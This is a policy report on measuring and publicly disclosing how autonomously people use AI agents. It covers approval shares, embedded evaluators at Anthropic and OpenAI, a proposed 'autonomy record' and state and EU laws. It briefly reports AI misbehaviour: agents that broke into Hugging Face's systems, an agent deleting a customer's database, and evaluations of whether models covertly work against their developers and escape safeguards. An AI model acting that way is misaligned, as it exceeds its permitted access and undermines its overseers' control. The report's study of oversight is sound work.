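Dashboards often measure how frequently people use a product rather than how much they delegate to it. According to Young, Microsoft's Copilot analytics sorts users into five tiers. Habitual users are those who used Copilot in at least nine of the last twelve weeks, and power users are habitual users who also average at least 15 actions a week. Someone who asks Copilot 15 questions a week and someone who hands it 15 tasks could both be power users. If a department moved from asking questions to delegating tasks, its tiers might not change.

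Managed settings, which administrators fix for all their staff, show what the organisation permits. Dated changes to them record its decisions, which helps to separate planned from unplanned rises in autonomy. If an administrator has blocked the mode that skips permission prompts and the share of actions that run without approval rises anyway, the cause must be something the settings still allow, such as users' own rules, an automated check or a model that asks fewer questions.

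One customer's figures are volatile because the numbers are small. In a team that runs 1,000 sessions a week, a single user with 100 of them could raise the auto-approval share by ten percentage points by changing one setting. Tracking that user's sessions would explain the jump, but Young argues that organisations should measure groups above a minimum size and never individuals, because scoring each person would turn the measurement into surveillance and make people distrust it.

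Customers have mixed incentives. Managers who pay for agents want staff to use them, and some may treat rising autonomy as a sign of success. But the customer suffers when an agent deletes its database, so it has a stronger reason than the vendor to track the indicators carefully. An industry association could pool figures from many customers. The organisations willing to contribute would probably be those that supervise their agents most closely, so the pooled figures would understate the level of autonomy, though the trend could still be informative.

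### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Later that month, executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), voluntarily promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the one-page accord did not set out how the reviews should work.

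Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting company, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access and was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and workspace. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November.

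None of the four OpenAI assignments covers how customers use its products. ITPro lists them as follows:

- Apollo Research examines whether selected models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- Goodfire analyses models while OpenAI trains them.
- METR assesses alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
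- Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier promise.

Evaluators could still track the indicators, and their skills would suit the work. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is hard to ensure that test results mean much outside the settings tested. Usage logs avoid that problem because they come from real use. Evaluators would check that the company had calculated its figures correctly and look for a dated decision behind each rise.

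Evaluators with access to a company's logs may still get incomplete data. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Reuters reports that they needed six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. Gaps would be harder to spot in an indicator, because a share calculated from incomplete logs doesn't show that anything is missing. An evaluator should therefore run the calculation on the full logs and compare the total number of sessions with a separate count, such as billing records.

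The main dispute has been over the right to publish. Reuters reported that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, although Amodei had said evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications. For firms new to the work, it reserved the right to approve reports. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval rights over the full text, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

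Redaction can remove the evidence that others need to check a result. On 5 November, METR published a report on the pace of AI development at Anthropic, prepared separately from the embedded programme. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had "redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the redacted details could help others speed up.

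That argument applies less to indicators of autonomy, because a rival can't learn how to train a model from the share of actions a person approved. If companies still consider the share itself commercially sensitive, an evaluator could set the baseline at 100 and publish only the change, so a rise from 20% to 25% would appear as 125.

Evaluators also have conflicts of interest. According to Tom's Guide, Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, which will pay directly for the evaluation. One condition in an open letter by evaluators, signed by more than 200 researchers, is that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Nonprofits without such business still depend on the companies for access. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack, but said that in making judgement calls about drafting and redacting,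 they took account of the risk that developers would stop inviting evaluators in after serious incidents.

Staff may also hesitate to talk to evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Evaluators need employees who feel free to say whether anyone decided on a rise in autonomy.

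One proposed safeguard would make it harder to compare companies. According to Reuters, the parties have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR, which now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, could still have separate teams apply the same written definition of an unapproved action at each company. That would give readers the first pair of comparable figures from different developers.

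### A workable division of labour

Developers should calculate the indicators, because only they have complete logs of their own products. They should also record their decisions before each release. Embedded evaluators should then rerun the calculations, check the records for a decision, and publish whether the figures are correct. This limits the damage from a developer's conflict of interest without requiring it to release private data.

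Index maintainers are best placed to audit default permissions, since they can run the same actions on many companies' products. Business customers should track the use that developers can't see, including agents the customers built themselves and runs with telemetry off. They can also apply a vendor's published definition to their own exported records and report actions that the vendor's software mislabels. Public institutes should track tools and sectors across the market and pass their findings to regulators with the power to ask companies for more information.

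An invented case shows how evidence from different trackers could be combined. A developer reports that 30% of sessions ran on full auto-approval, up from 28% the quarter before. An evaluator reruns the calculation and confirms the figure, but notices that it omits scheduled runs. There were 130 of these for every 1,000 sessions, all without a person, and including them raises the share to 38%. An index's audit shows that a recent release loosened the default for scheduled runs, and customers' records show that unapproved actions began to rise that week. The evaluator finds no document in which anyone chose this outcome, so the company has to review it as unplanned drift.

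The arrangement depends on the developer voluntarily sharing its logs and giving evaluators access. If the developer withdrew either one, audits of default settings, customers' records and public data on tools would still be available. These sources could show that permissions had loosened and that some customers were approving less, but not how much use had changed across the product. Only a body with legal powers could then obtain that figure.

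## What routine disclosure would have to contain

Evaluators, index maintainers and customers who might track autonomy need the same figures from developers at every release. A one-page autonomy record could supply them. No developer appears to publish one, although Anthropic has published enough about Claude Code to fill in part of it.

### A one-page autonomy record

The record names the product, the versions and the dates it covers, and has seven entries.

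| Entry | What the developer reports |
|---|---|
| Default mode | The permission mode in which new sessions start on each plan and surface, and when it last changed |
| Unprompted actions | The kinds of action that run in that mode without asking a person, marking those that an automated check reviews and those that nobody can undo |
| Delegated share | The share of sessions in which people delegate the work, and the number of sessions |
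| Run length | The median and 99.9th percentile turn, with actions per turn |
| Approvals and interruptions | Both per session and per 100 actions, and the share of prompts that users refuse |
| Changes of definition | Any new method or classifier, with one old sample calculated both ways |
| Decisions | Each decision meant to change how much people are involved, with its date and predicted effect |

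No entry may stay blank. If the developer has no figure, it writes "not measured", and if it has one but won't publish it, it writes "withheld" and gives the reason. Each usage figure appears beside the previous record's figure and the original baseline.

Some products change too often for their developers to publish a full record with every version. Claude Code's version number rose from 2.1.83 on 24 March 2026 to 2.1.283 by 28 September, which could mean 200 releases in about six months. A developer could update the settings entries with every version, since software can generate them from the product's configuration. It could publish the usage figures once a quarter, with weekly values in an attached file for anyone who wants to run a cumulative sum.

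### The record for Claude Code

| Entry | Public information | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Default mode | Auto mode in interactive terminal and Visual Studio Code sessions on every plan since late September 2026; Manual in scripted runs and under the health-privacy configuration | How many sessions start in each mode |
| Unprompted actions | Edits to most project files run without review. After a check, Claude can install listed packages, push to the project's branches and send a saved password to the service it belongs to | How often each kind runs, and how many actions nobody can undo |
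| Delegated share | None | The whole figure |
| Run length | Median about 45 seconds; 99.9th percentile over 45 minutes in early January 2026 | Percentiles since auto mode became the default |
| Approvals and interruptions | Users approved 97% of prompts in August 2026. In the February study, they interrupted 5% to 9% of turns, depending on experience | Prompts and interruptions per session |
| Changes of definition | None announced for these figures | A second measurement by the same method |
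| Decisions | The August change of default, which aimed at fewer approval prompts and longer unattended work | The predicted size of the effect |

Only the first two rows, which come from Anthropic's documentation, fully describe the current product. The run lengths date from when Claude Code asked for approval by default. A reader who combined them with the current default would wrongly conclude that the longest turns in auto mode last about 45 minutes.

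The change of default also affects how new figures compare with older ones. In February, Anthropic reported that experienced users ran over 40% of their sessions on full auto-approval. If the company now counted auto mode as full auto-approval, the share would probably jump. If it didn't, the share could fall as people who used to skip every check moved to auto mode. Anthropic would have to explain its choice under "changes of definition".

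The closest public figure for irreversible actions comes from the February study's API sample, which covers many customers' agents. Claude judged 0.8% of the 998,481 tool calls to be irreversible, such as those that sent an email to a customer. That is about 8,000 calls, so the record should give the number as well as the share.

Anthropic tells users about the new default in a notice that Claude Code displays the first time it starts one of their sessions in auto mode. The notice links to the documentation. It covers only that user's setting, so it doesn't provide a total for the product.

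Most other products would have emptier records, since Claude Code had the fullest safety information of any agent in the AI Agent Index.

### What existing rules require

None of the main laws, codes and accords requires a developer to publish how autonomously people use its products.

| Rule | Start | Main requirement | Does it reach autonomy in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025 | Model documentation; for the most powerful models, risk assessment and incident reports | Only as one factor in assessing risk |
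| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports | Only where it bears on catastrophic risk |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | The same |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | The same, plus yearly outside audits | The same |
| California SB 813 | By 2028 | The state designates expert verification organisations | Only if an organisation chooses to measure it |
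| California AB 1405 | By 2029 | AI auditors register and stay independent | No |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Voluntary promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator | Unspecified |
| System cards | With a new model | Mostly results of tests before release | Rarely |

The three state laws on frontier models share a core. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois act as closely tracking the definitions and thresholds of the other two. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer that deploys a new or substantially modified model of this size must publish a transparency report with details such as the model's release date, intended uses and any general restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million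 must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers can provide all this information in a system card.

A new model triggers SB 53's transparency report, but a product change doesn't. Nothing in the law appears to have required a report when Anthropic made auto mode the default setting in Claude Code in August. Nor did the law require one as users wrote more and more rules that let commands run without a prompt.

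The part of SB 53 that comes closest to covering autonomy in use is its definition of catastrophic risk, which includes cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". But the definition only covers the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A developer might study how people supervise its agents to assess this risk, but it would only have to publish a summary of the assessment. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither duty covers a gradual loss of supervision that hasn't yet caused an incident.

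Large developers must also send the state summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries are the law's nearest equivalent to a periodic report on use, but they don't cover external use, and California's public records law doesn't apply to them.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's act doesn't cover companies that only build applications on other developers' models. Such a company could remove every approval prompt from its coding agent and have nothing to report under the act.

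Illinois is the first of the three states to require outside verification. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists yearly independent audits among the act's requirements, along with rules on publishing the results. Large developers must follow a framework that concerns catastrophic risk, so auditors are unlikely to examine autonomy in ordinary use unless a developer's own framework mentions it.

California's two laws of September 2026 also concern verification. SB 813 requires a state agency to set up, by 2028, a process for designating verification organisations, but it doesn't require developers to hire one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). An early version would have made applicants plan for risks including "artificial intelligence model autonomy and exfiltration" (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026), but the final text names no specific risks. Even the early wording probably referred to what a model can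 do by itself rather than to how closely people supervise it.

AB 1405 places its duties on auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 nobody may sell a covered audit without registering, and auditors may not have financial ties that would impair their independence. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Since no state law requires figures on autonomy in use, auditors have no reason to check them in these audits.

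The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the act with the California and New York laws as rules that make developers assess and disclose how they manage risk. A model's "level of autonomy" is one factor the Commission considers when deciding whether it poses systemic risk. The voluntary code of practice goes further by asking signatories to monitor models after release, and it lists the level of human oversight among possible sources of risk. A signatory could use figures on autonomy in its assessments, but the code sets no common indicator of autonomy, and the full reports go to the EU's AI Office rather than to the public.

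The White House accord does not specify what outside reviewers should examine, so a company could ask its evaluator to check an autonomy record and count that review towards its promise under the accord.

### Duties to disclose and duties to design

A disclosure duty requires a developer to publish facts about its product, whereas a design duty requires it to build the product in a certain way, for example so that a person must approve every payment.

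Lawmakers have tended to start with design duties and then retreat to disclosure. New York's governor first signed a version of the RAISE Act that barred developers from deploying a frontier model without safeguards against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Michael Atleson, a lawyer quoted in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, called such obligations "fundamentally different" from describing risks. New York later replaced that version with one closer to California's. Earlier California proposals included a mandatory "kill switch" and third-party audits, but SB 53 has neither, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called SB 53 "very light-touch" because it relies on transparency.

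*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes autonomy certificates, each of which sets the maximum level at which an agent may operate. Because of that limit, the certificates would be a design duty if a law made them compulsory. The developer would submit the agent with evidence that it stays within the level, and an outside body would test it. In one proposed test, the agent first attempts tasks alone, and a standby user then gives more help in each round until it succeeds. This measures how much help the agent needs, but users may give it much more or much less.

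Disclosure currently suits drift better than a fixed limit because nobody knows which level of autonomy is too high for a general-purpose product. But a company can publish a worrying trend and do nothing about it. SB 53 offers a possible compromise by requiring large developers to write, publish and comply with their own safety frameworks. A similar rule for autonomy would let each company set its own thresholds, but require it to publish them and hold a review when an indicator crosses one. Companies could set very loose thresholds, but readers would be able to see them.

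### Objections to publishing the record

Most entries in the record don't require anyone to read users' work, because settings, run lengths and approvals come from configuration files and logs. The delegated share does require a model to classify transcripts, but researchers needn't see them. For its study of Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic used what it calls a privacy-preserving analysis. Very small groups pose a greater privacy risk. If only three customers use a particular plan through a particular cloud service, a separate figure for them could reveal how one of them works. The developer should merge such groups with larger ones instead of leaving them out.

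Developers may object that the record reveals trade secrets. Percentages and run lengths don't show how to train a model, but the number of sessions could help a rival estimate revenue, and a list of decisions could reveal product plans. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the original for five years. Under a similar rule, a developer could withhold the number of sessions from the public while showing its evaluator the full record. It could also file each decision with the evaluator before release and publish it afterwards, which would prove the date without alerting competitors early.

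The burden on small firms is a fair concern, but the usual legal threshold would be a poor solution. SB 53 exempts small developers based on computing power and revenue, but an agent's autonomy depends on neither. A threshold based on computing power would also exempt everyone who builds on another company's model. A threshold based on sessions per quarter would fit better. Small firms also have too few turns to estimate the 99.9th percentile reliably, so they could report the 99th instead. The smallest could fill in only the entries on settings and decisions.

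Readers can also draw misleading comparisons from published figures. After Anthropic's February study, the newsletter Latent Space reported that auto-approval rises with experience to more than 50% of sessions, but the study's text gives over 40%. The median turn in that study is more than twice as long as the one Baumann and colleagues found in public logs, partly because the two studies measured different users in different ways. A record with numbered definitions would make mistakes easier to correct, though people would still rank products. Voluntary disclosure can also be unfair, because a company that publishes its figures can look worse than one that publishes nothing.

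In the February study, Anthropic objected that it is too early to require specific interaction patterns. It argued that requiring a person to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", because experienced users move from approving actions to monitoring the agent and stepping in. Anthropic would rather ask whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene effectively. Its later experiment supports its doubt about the safety benefits, since testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because about five weeks after publishing the study it released auto mode, which such an approval requirement would have outlawed.

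The argument doesn't count against the autonomy record, because the record requires no particular pattern. Answering Anthropic's preferred question depends on evidence about how people supervise agents. The same study urges developers to invest in monitoring after release, but it doesn't say they should be required to publish the results.

A harder version of the objection is that disclosure can become a mandate in practice. If journalists treat a low approval count as a scandal, companies may add prompts that users click through without reading. The record reduces this risk by showing refusals next to approvals, but only a test with planted dangerous commands would show whether people read the prompts. Anthropic is right that the science is young, so any law should leave the definitions to a document that experts can revise every year or two.

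### A template, a telemetry standard or a law

| Route | Cost | Likely compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary template | Low: staff time to calculate and check the figures | A few large developers, probably those with good results |
| Shared telemetry standard | Medium: each vendor adapts its software and maintains it | Vendors with business customers who ask for it |
| Legal requirement | High: legislation, legal advice and enforcement | Nearly every company it covers, at least formally |

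A voluntary template could start at once, but experience suggests few companies would fill it in. When the AI Agent Index invited corrections, developers sent substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. California's legislature gave a similar reason for passing SB 53. It found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all reported consistently or in enough detail.

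A telemetry standard would specify what software records rather than what companies publish. Jellyfish Research has shown that this can work without a developer's full logs. It measured turns and human involvement from records that Claude Code exports through OpenTelemetry, then combined them with GitHub data on what the work produced. To do the same for every agent, vendors would have to agree on a few fields: when a turn starts and ends, whether a message came from a person or another agent, and what authorised each action. The last field matters most, since some of Cowork's records still list the same source whether a classifier or a setting approved the action.

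Customers could then calculate the same indicators for every product they use, and an evaluator could check a developer's record more easily. But the standard wouldn't require anyone to publish a figure. Most people on personal plans have no reason to collect telemetry, so the developer would remain their only source of these figures.

Only a law could make companies publish if they would rather not. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.6% of that revenue, so large developers might comply mainly to avoid a public lawsuit.

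A law that listed today's permission modes would also be out of date before it took effect. California's registry of auditors opens by 2029, more than two years after the governor signed the law establishing it, while Claude Code's auto mode went from preview to default in 143 days.

The three routes work best together. Developers that already have the data could adopt the template now, and vendors could settle the definitions as they build the telemetry standard. A later law could require the record from any company above a set number of sessions, whether or not it trains its own models, and refer to the standard for the details. The law should require an update whenever a default permission changes or a new model appears.

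California's SB 813 requires the state to convene working groups on standards for assessing AI, whose members must include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. The groups could draft common definitions of "unapproved action" and "delegated session" before the state designates its first verification organisations.
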